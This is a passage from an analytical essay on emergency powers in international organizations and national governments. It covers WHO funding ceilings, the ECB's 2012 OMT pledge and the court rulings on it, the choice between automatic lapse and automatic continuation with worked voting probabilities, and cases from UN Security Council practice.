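A first release of money can put members under pressure to pay for far more. CP24's *WHO launches US$518 million plan to curb Africa Ebola outbreak* (2026) reported that on 5 June WHO announced a six-month Ebola plan costing $518 million. That was more than 130 times what WHO's contingency fund had paid out. No government had a legal duty to pay for the plan, but once an organization has opened treatment centres and hired nurses, donors find it politically harder to refuse money to continue the work than to start it.

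In the UN's regular budget the pressure is legal as well. After committing money for unforeseen expenses, the Secretary-General must submit supplementary estimates, and what the Assembly approves becomes part of members' compulsory dues. The Assembly could refuse, but the suppliers would still expect payment. (Whether members must pay for an operation that lacked proper authority is a separate dispute.)

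The other common way to get around a ceiling is to split one payment into several. How easy this is depends on what counts towards the ceiling. The Secretary-General's $8 million is a total for the year, so splitting does not help him. The $10 million limit applies to each Security Council decision, so two decisions at $9 million each would stay under it. At WHO, the $50,000 limit on grants applies to the total for "a single event", but the manual does not make clear whether earlier requests count towards the $500,000 above which a more senior official must approve.

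WHO often pays in instalments. It released $500,000 for an Ebola outbreak in the DRC on 3 September 2025 and $1.5 million five days later. Several other releases sit at or just below $500,000, including $499,279 for Yemen in October 2025. Speed is a better explanation for these amounts than evasion, because requests up to $500,000 can go through within 24 hours. The larger Ebola instalments openly exceeded that threshold, and a diphtheria release in October 2026 came to $500,126, an amount nobody trying to avoid a signature would have requested. WHO also keeps all the releases for one event in a single account, so an auditor can add them up.

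The three-month limit can be extended in a similar way, because it restarts if an emergency escalates significantly. The head of the emergencies programme decides whether to restart it, after a new risk assessment or grading and confirmation from a second official. This is reasonable when an epidemic spreads to a new province. In a war that gets worse every few months, it could turn a bridging fund into a regular source of income, although the manual forbids using the fund for the programme's ongoing costs.

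A ceiling on spending is easy to check and does not require members to foresee the crisis. It works rather well for acts that consist mostly of buying things, but it does not limit an act that costs almost nothing, such as a declaration that prompts governments to close their borders.

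## A promise that cannot be taken back: the European Central Bank in 2012

On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised in a speech to do whatever it took to save the euro. Making the promise required no spending, and the ECB has never bought any bonds under the programme that grew out of it. A limit on what Draghi could spend would therefore not have restrained him.

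The ECB sets interest rates for the countries that share the euro (17 in 2012). It is an institution of the European Union, so courts can review its acts, which is rarely true of other international organizations. The president chairs the Governing Council, which takes the main decisions and is made up of the ECB's executive board and the governors of the national central banks. The EU treaties forbid all of them to take instructions from governments. No member government had a vote when the Council later approved what Draghi had done.

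### A currency without a common treasury

In *From Frankfurt with love* (2025), Klaas Knot, who ran the Dutch central bank and sat on the Council for almost 14 years, describes how the crisis arose. The euro's founders left taxes, spending and borrowing to national governments, barred the ECB from financing them, and expected any government's debt problems to stay local. After the 2008 financial crisis, Greece's debts became unsustainable. In other countries private debts turned into public ones, and investors demanded higher interest from several governments at once. The governments created rescue funds, but these were too small to end the panic. By mid-2012 investors feared that Spain or Italy might leave the euro and repay its debts in a new, weaker currency, and they charged extra interest for that risk.

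### The speech in London

In *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, Draghi (2012) said that within its mandate the ECB was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and added, "And believe me, it will be enough." He named no measure, amount or date, but later in the speech he said that the extra interest governments were paying fell within the mandate if it stopped the ECB's rate decisions from reaching the economy.

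Spain's ten-year borrowing cost fell to 7% that day from a recent record of 7.6%, according to BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012). Draghi could speak for the ECB, but committing it to buy anything required a decision by the Council, which was due to meet a week later.

### What the Council knew beforehand

Draghi and his colleagues gave different accounts of whether the other Council members had known he would make the remarks. When a journalist asked him about this on 2 August, Draghi replied that the Council had already discussed every word of the remarks and that nothing had surprised his colleagues, according to the transcript in Draghi and Constâncio's *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (2012). Reuters' *Inside Mario Draghi's euro rescue plan* (2012), based mostly on anonymous interviews, reported that none of his colleagues had known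 he would make such a sweeping promise.

Both accounts can be true, because the journalist asked about advance notice and Draghi answered about content. The Council may well have talked at length about the mandate and the extra interest without agreeing that its president should promise the markets anything. Another journalist reminded Draghi that, after the July meeting, he had said the Council had not even discussed non-standard measures, and Draghi did not dispute this. If this is right, the Council cannot have approved a pledge in July to use such measures.

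A partial plan did exist. On 17 June Draghi and a small circle asked staff for a blueprint that combined conditions set by the rescue funds with effectively unlimited support from the ECB. The full Council saw it only after the speech. *A hawk's education* (Jones, 2026) bases this account on a history of the ECB's crisis policy by Massimo Rostagno, a senior ECB official, and colleagues.

Some of those involved later spoke on the record to Bloomberg. Knot asked Draghi in early July whether he had something in mind, and Draghi said that he had nothing concrete yet but that it needed to be big. Christian Noyer, then governor of the Bank of France and close to Draghi, said that Draghi was relying on the system to invent the plan. Tim Geithner, then US Treasury Secretary, called the remarks "totally impromptu" in an interview quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, and said that Draghi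 had no plan when the two met afterwards. The June blueprint suggests that Geithner exaggerated the lack of a plan, though he may be right that the wording was impromptu.

On this evidence, Draghi had discussed the problem with the whole Council and a possible answer with a few members, but he does not seem to have cleared the promise with any of them.

### Six weeks to agree the terms

One of Draghi's first calls after the speech was to Jens Weidmann, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Weidmann's reaction was lukewarm, Bloomberg reports. The next day the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, François Hollande, said they were determined to do everything to protect the euro area. On 30 July Weidmann told Draghi in person that he would oppose any return to buying government bonds. Over dinner on 1 August several governors, including Knot, had reservations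 about a bond-buying proposal, but according to Reuters only Weidmann was firmly against it.

On 2 August the Council announced that it "may" buy bonds on a scale adequate to its objective, and asked its committees to work out how. Draghi called this guidance, not yet a decision. Investors had hoped for details and were disappointed. Draghi also said that the Council had unanimously endorsed the London pledge, and that Weidmann had reservations about bond purchases. This endorsement, reported seven days after the pledge, is the closest thing in the episode to approval after the fact.

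The Council voted on the details on 6 September, with one member against. It called the programme Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set out the terms:

| Term | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| The government must first have a programme with a euro area rescue fund, under strict conditions | In 2011 Italy's prime minister dropped promised reforms days after the ECB began buying Italian bonds |
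| The ECB focuses on bonds with one to three years to run | Short-term lending is close to a central bank's ordinary business |
| The ECB sets no limit on the amount in advance | Speculators cannot wait for the money to run out |
| The ECB ranks equally with other creditors | Private investors feared that it would be repaid first and leave them with larger losses |
| The ECB withdraws as much money from the banking system as it puts in | Germans in particular feared inflation |
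| The Council decides at its own discretion when to start and stop | Meeting the conditions does not give a government a right to support |

### Why nobody had to buy anything

Suppose a safe one-year bond pays 1%, and investors see a 5% chance that a certain country will leave the euro during the year and repay in a currency worth 40% less. They will then lend to its government at about 3.1%. If they raise their estimate of that chance to 15%, they will want about 7.4%. A government borrowing €200 billion that year would then pay almost €9 billion more in interest. The extra cost damages its finances, so investors' fear of an exit makes one more likely. Draghi called this a "bad equilibrium".

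A believable promise to buy bonds reverses the process. If investors trust the ECB to buy as much as necessary, they might put the chance of exit at 1% and lend at 1.4%. At that rate they have no reason to sell to the ECB. A rescue fund with a fixed sum is less convincing, because if it has €300 billion and nervous investors hold €800 billion of bonds, each of them wants to sell before the fund is empty. The ECB can create euros, so investors don't need to rush to sell.

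Spain's ten-year borrowing cost was just above 2% by late 2014, according to HuffPost. The promise cannot account for the whole fall from 7.6%, because the ECB had also cut its interest rates, inflation had dropped, and investors had begun to expect large bond purchases for other reasons. *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2016) gives a better estimate by measuring how bond yields moved around the announcements and allowing for other economic news. Two-year yields fell by about two percentage points in Italy and Spain and hardly changed in Germany and France. This fits the idea that the promise removed a fear about particular countries, since a general fall in interest rates would have lowered yields in all four.

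Peter Praet, then the ECB's chief economist, believed that only Draghi could have stopped the panic. But in an interview, *Peter Praet revisits the ECB's unconventional monetary policy response to the euro* (Christie, 2019), he also credited the June 2012 summit, where governments had agreed to build a banking union and stronger crisis funds. Draghi's promise might have had much less effect if he had made it a year earlier.

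### Irreversible because others rely on it

Formally, the Council could have rejected the pledge on 2 August. In the invented country above, suppose the speech had cut investors' estimate of the chance of exit from 15% to 10%, and the interest rate from 7.4% to 5.2%. The Council then announces that the president was speaking only for himself. Investors learn that most of the euro's central bankers do not want to rescue it, and they raise their estimate to 25%. The government must now pay 12.2%, compared with 7.4% before the speech.

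A Council member who thought the promise was a mistake would still have had good reason to vote for it, because rejecting it would have left the euro area worse off than if Draghi had said nothing. So the ratification of 2 August is weak evidence that the members would have approved the pledge if he had asked them first.

Draghi's speech became practically irreversible because other people had acted on it, although it was not physically or legally hard to undo. Investors had bought bonds, and the leaders of Germany and France had publicly said much the same thing. An act like this becomes harder to reverse as more people rely on it, and an executive head who chooses the audience and the moment can strongly influence how many do. HuffPost made a similar point about Germany. If Draghi surprised the German government, he forced it to accept a statement that it would probably have refused in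 negotiations.

The Council still controlled the terms. It tied purchases to rescue programmes and focused them on short-term bonds, and those who sympathized with Weidmann won stricter conditions than they might otherwise have got. They could do this because Draghi had promised so few specifics. On 2 August he pointed out, correctly, that his speech had not mentioned a bond-buying programme, although his remarks about the interest governments were paying had given investors good reason to expect one.

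It is harder to say whether Draghi needed to act alone. The Council was due to meet in a week, so the usual excuse that the members could not be assembled is weak. But asking more than twenty central bankers about the promise could easily have led to a leak, and a public quarrel with the Bundesbank before any promise existed might have done more harm than silence. Draghi could at least have telephoned Weidmann before the speech instead of after it, but he would have risked an argument he was not sure of winning.

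### What the judges could still change

In January 2014, after complaints from citizens and politicians, Germany's Constitutional Court found that OMT probably exceeded the ECB's powers. It then made its first referral to the EU's Court of Justice, as Hinarejos (2015) notes. The German judges suggested that the programme might be acceptable if the ECB limited the amount of bonds it bought, took no part in a debt write-off and interfered with market prices as little as possible. By then investors had relied on the promise for nearly eighteen months. The ECB had to concede before the German court that its "unlimited" programme had some limits, Bloomberg reports. Both descriptions were defensible, because the ECB had set no ceiling but a country has only so many short-term bonds.

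The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on OMT on 16 June 2015 in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2015), usually called Gauweiler after one of the German claimants. The Court first had to decide whether OMT was monetary policy, which belongs to the ECB, or economic policy, which belongs mainly to governments. It considered the programme's aim, which was to make the ECB's interest rates work throughout the euro area, and its tools, since the ECB's Statute allows it to buy bonds in the market. The Court held that some indirect effect on economic policy did not turn the programme into economic policy.

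The Court then tested whether OMT was proportionate, meaning that it was suitable for its aim and went no further than necessary. Because economists disagree about such questions and the ECB has to rely on forecasts, the Court allowed the ECB broad discretion and looked only for a manifest error. In return, the ECB must examine the relevant facts carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons. The Court found that OMT met the test. It accepted the lack of a fixed limit partly because the programme covered only certain bonds of countries that met its conditions.

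The last issue was the treaty ban on financing governments. The ECB may not buy bonds directly from a government, and the Court held that it may not achieve the same result through the market. It must therefore wait some time after a government sells a bond before buying it, and it must not announce its purchases in a way that makes banks certain they can resell the bond to it. Hinarejos, in *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme*, stresses that the programme is lawful only as long as the ECB observes such safeguards.

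After the Court's ruling, the euro gained about half a cent against the dollar for a few hours, according to *Mutually Assured Discretion* (Goldmann 2015). Most people had expected the result since January, when the Court's Advocate General rejected the German view. Nothing suggests that the judges decided as they did because of the markets. But a ruling against OMT would have removed a promise that had supported almost three years of borrowing, so they faced a bigger version of the Council's problem on 2 August.

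In June 2016 the German court accepted the programme, despite serious doubts about the EU court's reasoning. It allowed the Bundesbank to take part only if:

- the ECB does not announce purchases in advance;
- it limits their volume from the outset;
- it leaves a minimum time between a bond's issue and its purchase;
- it buys only from countries that can still borrow in the market;
- it holds bonds to maturity only in exceptional cases;
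- it stops buying, and sells what it has, once the intervention is no longer necessary.

The second condition is hard to reconcile with a programme that works because investors think the money cannot run out. An unpublished ceiling might satisfy the judges, but investors would still know that one existed. The ECB has never used OMT, so nobody knows whether the promise would remain credible under the conditions.

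The German court went further in May 2020, in a case about a different programme. The ECB had begun buying government bonds on a large scale in 2015 to raise low inflation, and the EU's court had upheld these purchases in 2018. The German judges refused to follow that ruling because, in their view, the ECB had not shown that it had weighed its aim against the effects on savers and house prices, among other things. They ruled that the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part unless the Council showed this within three months. The ECB handed over documents that explained its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued.

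None of these rulings reversed a purchase or cancelled a promise. The courts probably had more influence before they ruled. Jones writes that Knot wanted OMT's conditions to be strong enough to anticipate the German court's objections. In September 2012, the first judgment on the programme was still years away.

### Risk without a parliamentary vote

The *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (Draghi and Constâncio, 2012) records Draghi's legal defence of OMT on 6 September. He said that the treaty forbids the ECB to buy bonds from governments but not from other investors. The ECB's Statute lists purchases in the market among its tools. He also argued that the ECB could not keep prices stable if its decisions no longer affected Spanish or Italian firms. On this view, OMT made monetary policy effective again, and the ECB already had a duty to conduct that policy.

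Weidmann and other critics saw OMT as a way to finance governments without voters' approval. If a country defaulted on bonds held under OMT, the national central banks would share the loss according to their stakes in the ECB, and Germany's share was about 27%. If the ECB had bought €100 billion of a country's bonds and lost 30% of the money, the Bundesbank's part of the loss would have been about €8 billion. That would eventually have reduced the profits it pays to the German treasury without a vote in parliament, but parliament would have had to vote before Germany spent €8 billion on aid to the same country.

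In *Interview with Süddeutsche Zeitung* (Hagelüken and Zydra, 2012), the interviewers put this objection to Draghi. He replied that parliaments would have a say in the rescue programmes that had to come first. When the interviewers pointed out that parliaments would not decide how much the ECB risked, he agreed and said that monetary policy had to remain independent.

The conditions attached to OMT partly answer the objection that the ECB acts without political approval, because they give governments and some parliaments a role before it can buy. But they strengthen the objection that the purchases are not monetary policy. If they are, it is odd to stop them because a government has broken a promise about pensions or taxes. A journalist raised this on 6 September, and the German court later used a similar argument. Draghi answered that buying bonds would not work unless the government also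 corrected the policies that had caused the trouble. That is reasonable as economics, but it implies that the programme depends on judgements about how a country runs its budget.

The legal case for OMT therefore looks stronger than the democratic one. Merkel did back Draghi publicly in mid-August, which Reuters describes as crucial, and some former ECB officials told Proto Thema that he had carefully cultivated her support. Her approval made the programme politically possible, but it was not a vote and did not bind her parliament. When asked on 2 August whether he had shown his plan to the heads of state, Draghi said no and added that "they might not even want to know". He may have been right, because a government can benefit from a rescue more comfortably if it never had to vote for one.

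Critics made the same complaint about the ECB's later, much larger bond purchases. Fortune (2019) reported that half a dozen of Draghi's colleagues had publicly dissented from the decision to restart them, and that Weidmann led those who thought the purchases blurred the line between monetary and fiscal policy. These purchases had a different purpose from OMT, and the ECB actually made them, so the risk to public money was real.

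In July 2022 the ECB began raising interest rates to bring down inflation, and investors again demanded higher interest from the governments with the highest debts. Its Governing Council created the Transmission Protection Instrument, which lets the ECB buy a country's bonds when disorderly markets push up its borrowing costs more than its economic situation justifies. A country does not need a rescue programme to qualify. The Council itself considers whether the government follows the EU's budget rules and can sustain its debt, so national parliaments do not have the say that OMT gave them.

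The Council agreed on this instrument before the president, Christine Lagarde, announced its terms. Knot says the gaps between governments' borrowing costs stopped growing even as rates rose quickly that autumn. According to Jones, the ECB had used neither instrument by March 2026. A promise of this kind can thus calm markets even when the members approve it first. Lagarde's task was easier than Draghi's, though, because the panic was milder and investors remembered 2012.

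## What happens if the members do not vote: automatic lapse or automatic continuation

The ECB's Governing Council endorsed Draghi's promise a week after he made it, so nobody had to ask what would have happened without its endorsement. Other governing bodies postpone such a vote, lack a quorum or never put the act on the agenda. The most important choice in drafting an emergency power is probably whether the act then ends on its set date (automatic lapse) or stands (automatic continuation), because this determines whether the executive head and her supporters or the members who object must assemble a majority.

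The number of members needed to approve or end an act matters as much as the default. An act that lapses without approval is still very likely to survive if only one member in ten must approve it, and an act that continues by default is very easy to end if any single member can do so by objecting.

### Seven members and three rules

Suppose seven states run an organization and its director issues an emergency order. Each state backs the order with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and all seven vote.

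If the order lapses unless all seven approve, it survives with probability 0.7⁷ = 0.082, or 8%.

If it lapses unless four approve, the chance of survival is the sum of four cases:

- exactly four supporters: 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³ = 0.227
- exactly five: 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² = 0.318
- exactly six: 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 = 0.247
- all seven: 0.7⁷ = 0.082

The total is 0.874, or 87%. (The 35 is the number of ways to pick four states out of seven, and the 21 and the 7 are the same count for five and six.)

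If the order stands unless at least five of the seven members object, and each objects with probability 0.3, the chance that they end it is 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7 + 0.3⁷ = 0.029, so the order survives 97% of the time.

The rise from 87% to 97% comes entirely from the size of the majority required. If all seven members vote, an order that stands unless four object also survives 87% of the time, because fewer than four supporters means at least four objectors. The default itself changes the result only when some members don't vote. If each state has a 20% chance of missing the meeting, whatever its view of the order, an order that needs four approvals survives 63% of the time, and one that stands unless four object survives 94% of the time.

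States also tend to vote with their allies or with a large neighbour. Suppose three of the seven always vote together, another three do the same, and the last votes alone, and that each bloc and the lone state backs the order with probability 0.7.

| Rule | Seven independent states | Two blocs of three and one single state | One bloc of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless all seven approve | 8% | 34% | 70% |
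| Lapses unless four approve | 87% | 78% | 70% |
| Stands unless five object | 97% | 91% | 70% |

Bloc voting narrows the difference between the rules, and if all seven states vote together, the rules give the same result. Blocs also change how much influence each state has. With two blocs of three and one state voting alone, any two of these groups can supply the four votes needed to approve, so the single state has as much influence as a bloc. If five must object, the single state's vote never matters, because the two blocs together have six votes, while one bloc and the single state have only four.

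### What a wrong default costs

Let *q* be the chance that an order is a mistake, *H* the harm from ending an order that the members still need, and *K* the harm from keeping a mistaken one until the members can next vote. If nobody votes, the expected harm is (1 − *q*) × *H* under automatic lapse and *q* × *K* under automatic continuation. Lapse is therefore better when *q* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *K*).

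In the invented canal case, closing the lock cost shipping companies $2 million a day, and a failed gate would have done $400 million of damage. Suppose the board goes a week without voting. If the closure continues, it costs $14 million whether or not it was needed. If it lapses and the gate is about to fail, the damage is $400 million, which is $386 million more than continuing would have cost. Automatic lapse is better only if the chance that the closure is a mistake exceeds 386/400, or 96.5%. If a failed gate would do only $20 million of damage, the threshold is 6/20, or 30%.

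The answer also changes with time. In the first days of a crisis, the members may be unable to meet, and an automatic lapse could end a needed order by accident. Later, the danger has often passed, so *q* is higher, and each further month of a mistaken order does more damage to the people it affects. This favours automatic continuation until the members have had a fair chance to meet, and automatic lapse after that.

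A similar comparison helps in choosing how many votes to require. Suppose each of the seven states independently has a 70% chance of backing a needed order and a 30% chance of backing a mistaken one. Requiring four approvals keeps 87% of needed orders and 13% of mistaken ones. Letting an order stand unless five states object keeps 97% of needed orders and 35% of mistaken ones. If half of all orders are mistakes, the five-objection rule is better than requiring four approvals only when ending a needed order does more than 2.3 times as much harm as keeping a mistaken one. Under the same assumption, requiring unanimity is better than requiring four approvals only when keeping a mistaken order does more than 6.3 times as much harm as ending a needed one.

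Real governments vote on their interests as well as their judgement, so these ratios are only a guide. Another reason to prefer lapse in doubtful cases is that the executive head can organize a vote in favour more easily than an injured minority can organize one against. She can call the meeting, her staff write the papers, and she usually knows most about the crisis. The IEA's founders worried more about governments that would stall, so they required a vote to block emergency measures rather than to approve them.

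### Twenty-one days in South Africa

South Africa's constitution, in the text published by Acts Online, ends a state of emergency after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. In an Assembly of 400, the first extension needs a majority of the members, or 201 votes, and every later one needs 60%, or 240 votes. Because the thresholds count all members, being absent has the same effect as voting against. If 150 members are absent, a second extension needs the votes of 240 of the 250 present.

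Under a separate section on war in Acts Online's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996), if Parliament is not sitting when the president declares a state of national defence, the president must summon it within seven days. The declaration lapses unless Parliament approves it.

When COVID-19 arrived, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law instead of using either provision. A minister could extend it month by month without a vote in the Assembly, and the government kept it in force for more than two years. In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs*, before the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa, the main opposition party at the time argued that this was in effect a state of emergency. Whether or not that argument was legally sound, the strict rule did not restrain the government in the largest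 crisis since the rule was adopted, because it could use a less demanding power instead.

### How American emergencies came to continue by default

In the early 1970s a US Senate committee began studying what would happen if Congress ended a national emergency President Truman had declared in 1950. It found three others still in force, including one over a postal strike. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The original Act let the two chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each and no presidential signature.

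In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not use such a "legislative veto". Congress could change someone's legal position only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), Congress changed the procedure in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president who wants to keep an emergency needs only 34 of the 100 senators. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that a disagreement with the president would lead to the same impasse under either kind of resolution. Under the original Act, however, a majority in both chambers could have ended the emergency without the president's agreement.

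By February 2025 members of Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and one had become law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on every emergency. A Senate committee met for this purpose twice in 1980, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting for about 25 years. An emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice. Like the three-month expiry of the WHO's recommendations, this leaves renewal to the person the deadline is supposed to restrain. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later.

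A majority that doesn't want to vote can also suspend the deadline for voting. The Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution and the chamber three more to vote on it. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) reported that in March 2025 the House of Representatives adopted a rule that paused the count of calendar days for President Trump's tariff emergencies. Reason's *The House just reclaimed its tariff power from Trump* (2026) lists further rules of this kind in April and September. On 10 February 2026 the House refused to extend the pause again, by 217 votes to 214, according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). The next day it voted to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, which Desrochers and Hill (2026) called a symbolic rebuke. The vote was 219 to 211, short of the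 287 needed for a two-thirds majority of those voting.

Later that month the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on other grounds. In that case, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote about a "retrieval problem". *Delegation Running Ratchet* explains that a bare majority of Congress can give the president a power, but taking it back is likely to require a supermajority. Lawfare replies that Congress has other tools, such as control of spending. That tool is weak against a tariff, which brings money in. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026) proposes restoring the old procedure. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a bill that would have reversed the default, so that an emergency expired after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

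The founders of an international organization don't face the obstacle that *Chadha* created. They can write a treaty that lets a simple majority of the board end an emergency act, with no role for the executive head in that decision.

### Rules that let one member decide

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses an extreme form of continuation for the rulings of its dispute panels. Before 1995, adopting a panel's report required a consensus including the losing state, which could therefore block it. Now, according to Public Citizen's *WTO and Democracy*, a ruling binds unless all the members agree to reject it. The winner would have to agree too, so adoption is practically automatic. In the seven-state example, an order that lapses only if all seven object stays in force 99.98% of the time. This rule suits a ruling between two parties, because the loser nearly always has a reason to object.

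Other decisions in the WTO's dispute system still require consensus, including appointments to its appeals body. The United States blocked these appointments, and from December 2019 the body had too few members to hear a case. A losing state could then hold up adoption of a report by appealing, which in effect restored the old veto.

In the UN Security Council, a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Sanctions without an end date continue until the Council passes another resolution, so one permanent member can keep them in force by vetoing that resolution. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. It mattered greatly for the sanctions on Iraq. MERIP (1995) described the conditions for lifting them as vague enough for each permanent member to interpret in its own way.

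Sanctions on North Korea have no end date either. Russia and China have tried to ease them since 2019, according to RTHK's *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N Korea sanctions* (2024). But the mandate of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions lapsed every year unless it was renewed. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. This ended the monitoring but not the sanctions, because only the panel needed a vote to continue.

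Automatic lapse can also produce a result that neither side proposed. In August 2023 the Council considered two draft resolutions on its sanctions in Mali. Security Council Report's *Mali* (2023) explains that both would have kept the sanctions for another year, but Russia's would have dissolved the expert panel. The other draft received 13 votes, according to the United Nations, but Russia vetoed it. Russia's draft also failed, and VOA reported that the sanctions ended the next day.

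These deadlocks have become more likely. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 37 drafts vetoed between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years.

Caron suggested that the Council set time limits, or specify in each resolution an easier vote for ending the measure it creates. Opinio Juris' *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015) recounts that a lawyer at one permanent member's mission quickly dismissed the second idea. But in 2015 the Council went further in Resolution 2231, which lifted sanctions on Iran under a nuclear deal. If any participating state reported serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* notes that some diplomats called this "reversing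 the power of the veto". France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in August 2025. The UN restored the sanctions a month later, although Russia and China disputed the move's legality.

Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, breaks such a clause into three parts: who can trigger it, what they must believe or show, and how soon it takes effect. Galbraith thinks letting a single state trigger it was worth the drawbacks for the Iran deal, but recommends a higher threshold in most other cases. Two permanent members, a majority of the Council or the Secretary-General could hold the power instead. The same three parts would be useful in an emergency clause because they let members make an act easier to end without making it lapse on a fixed date.

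### A larger majority each time

Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, proposed in 2004 that emergency powers after a terrorist attack should need a larger majority at each renewal. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, and for two if it was not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later period 80%. The purpose, which Ackerman restates in *This Is Not a War* (2004), is to prevent permanent and widespread damage to fundamental rights.

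On a board of seven, those steps require four votes, then five, five again and six. If each state independently has a 70% chance of backing the order, the chances of passing are 87%, 65%, 65% and 33%. If the states decided afresh each time, the order would pass all four rounds 12% of the time, compared with 58% if four votes were enough in every round. If the states never changed their minds, the figures would be 33% and 87%, respectively.

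Ackerman expected the rule to change behaviour before anyone lost a vote. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the power carefully. A legislator can back the emergency at first, when refusing would look reckless, and oppose it later without seeming weak. The proposal also gives opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents, because a minority can't judge a renewal if it has only the government's account.

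In the main reply, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) see such proposals as part of a wider fashion for abandoning the constitution in times of danger, and they distrust the whole idea. If ordinary law should also govern a crisis, a separate set of emergency rules may do damage merely by existing. Officials will be tempted to use them for moderate problems, as Ackerman concedes, and a measure that has won 80% of the vote may look too legitimate for a judge to question.

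This objection is serious for a country with strong courts, but it carries less weight for an international organization, where the alternative to written emergency rules is often the executive head's own view of her implied powers. A more practical difficulty is that some dangers last a long time. At the 80% stage, two states out of seven can end an order that the other five still need, and they may do it to win a concession on something else. Ackerman designed the scheme for occasional attacks and did not expect it to work in a conflict that lasts for years. An epidemic can easily outlast six months, so rising majorities seem better suited to orders that restrict members or take something from them than to orders that pay for nurses.

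Unless renewal gets harder each time, it easily becomes a habit. Israel's parliament can renew a state of emergency for a year at a time by simple majority, and in 2004 the country was still under one, 56 years after its founding. Each renewal is a small decision, and members can justify it by pointing to the earlier ones.

### Empty chairs and new names

A quorum can give a losing minority control of the result. Suppose a board of seven needs five members present to vote, and an order lapses unless four approve it. Four members support the order and three oppose it. The three would lose a vote, but if they stay away, the board has no quorum and the order lapses. Under automatic continuation, three supporters of an order can stay away to keep it in force against four objectors.

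The simplest remedy is to drop the quorum for this one vote and require the votes of four of the seven members, however many attend. The three then gain nothing by staying away. Absence can even harm a member's own interests. In 1950 the Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council, and the others approved military help for South Korea without it. Sometimes, though, the crisis prevents delegates from attending or voting remotely. A single extension of a few days would give them time to vote, provided somebody other than the executive head certifies the reason.

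It is harder to stop an executive from letting an order lapse and reissuing it under another name. After the Supreme Court's ruling in February 2026, President Trump imposed a 10% tariff under a law that allows it for only 150 days. As the period ran out in July, the administration used a different section of the same law to introduce tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners, this time citing forced labour (Wiseman and Anderson, 2026, *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*). The new tariffs differed from the old one in that they varied by country and exempted two-thirds of the trade they nominally covered. But the time limit hardly changed the overall level. Fritz (2026), in *The US tariff level barely moves as Section 122 lapses*, calculated that the average US tariff went from 11.0% to 11.2%.

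Under Ackerman's scheme, a new emergency declared after an old one expires needs the majority that the old one had reached, and the requirement falls by one step every two months. An executive head who lost a vote at 80% would need 80% to start again the next day. To be effective, the rule has to cover any order with substantially the same effect, whatever its title and whichever of her powers the head cites. Otherwise she could close a canal under her emergency powers, let the order lapse on Friday, and close the canal again on Saturday under her maintenance powers.

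## Testing afterwards whether the act was lawful: the Certain Expenses opinion

Members can vote to keep an emergency act and still disagree about whether the executive head had the right to do it. This disagreement has financial consequences when the act has to be paid for. By the end of 1961 the United Nations was short of cash because most members had not paid for its military operation in the Congo, and many had not paid for an earlier one in Egypt. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs counted as expenses that all members must share. The Court's answer, *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), is still the leading opinion on when an organization acts beyond its legal powers (ultra vires) and on what later approval can do for an executive head's acts.

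### Egypt, the Congo and the bill

In late October 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. British and French vetoes blocked the Security Council, which passed the matter to the General Assembly. On 4 November the Assembly asked the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, for a plan for an emergency force, and he produced the first part the same day. By 7 November the Assembly had set up a command and accepted his definition of the force's job, with no votes against either decision. The troops would enter Egypt only with its consent, and would help maintain calm while the foreign armies left.

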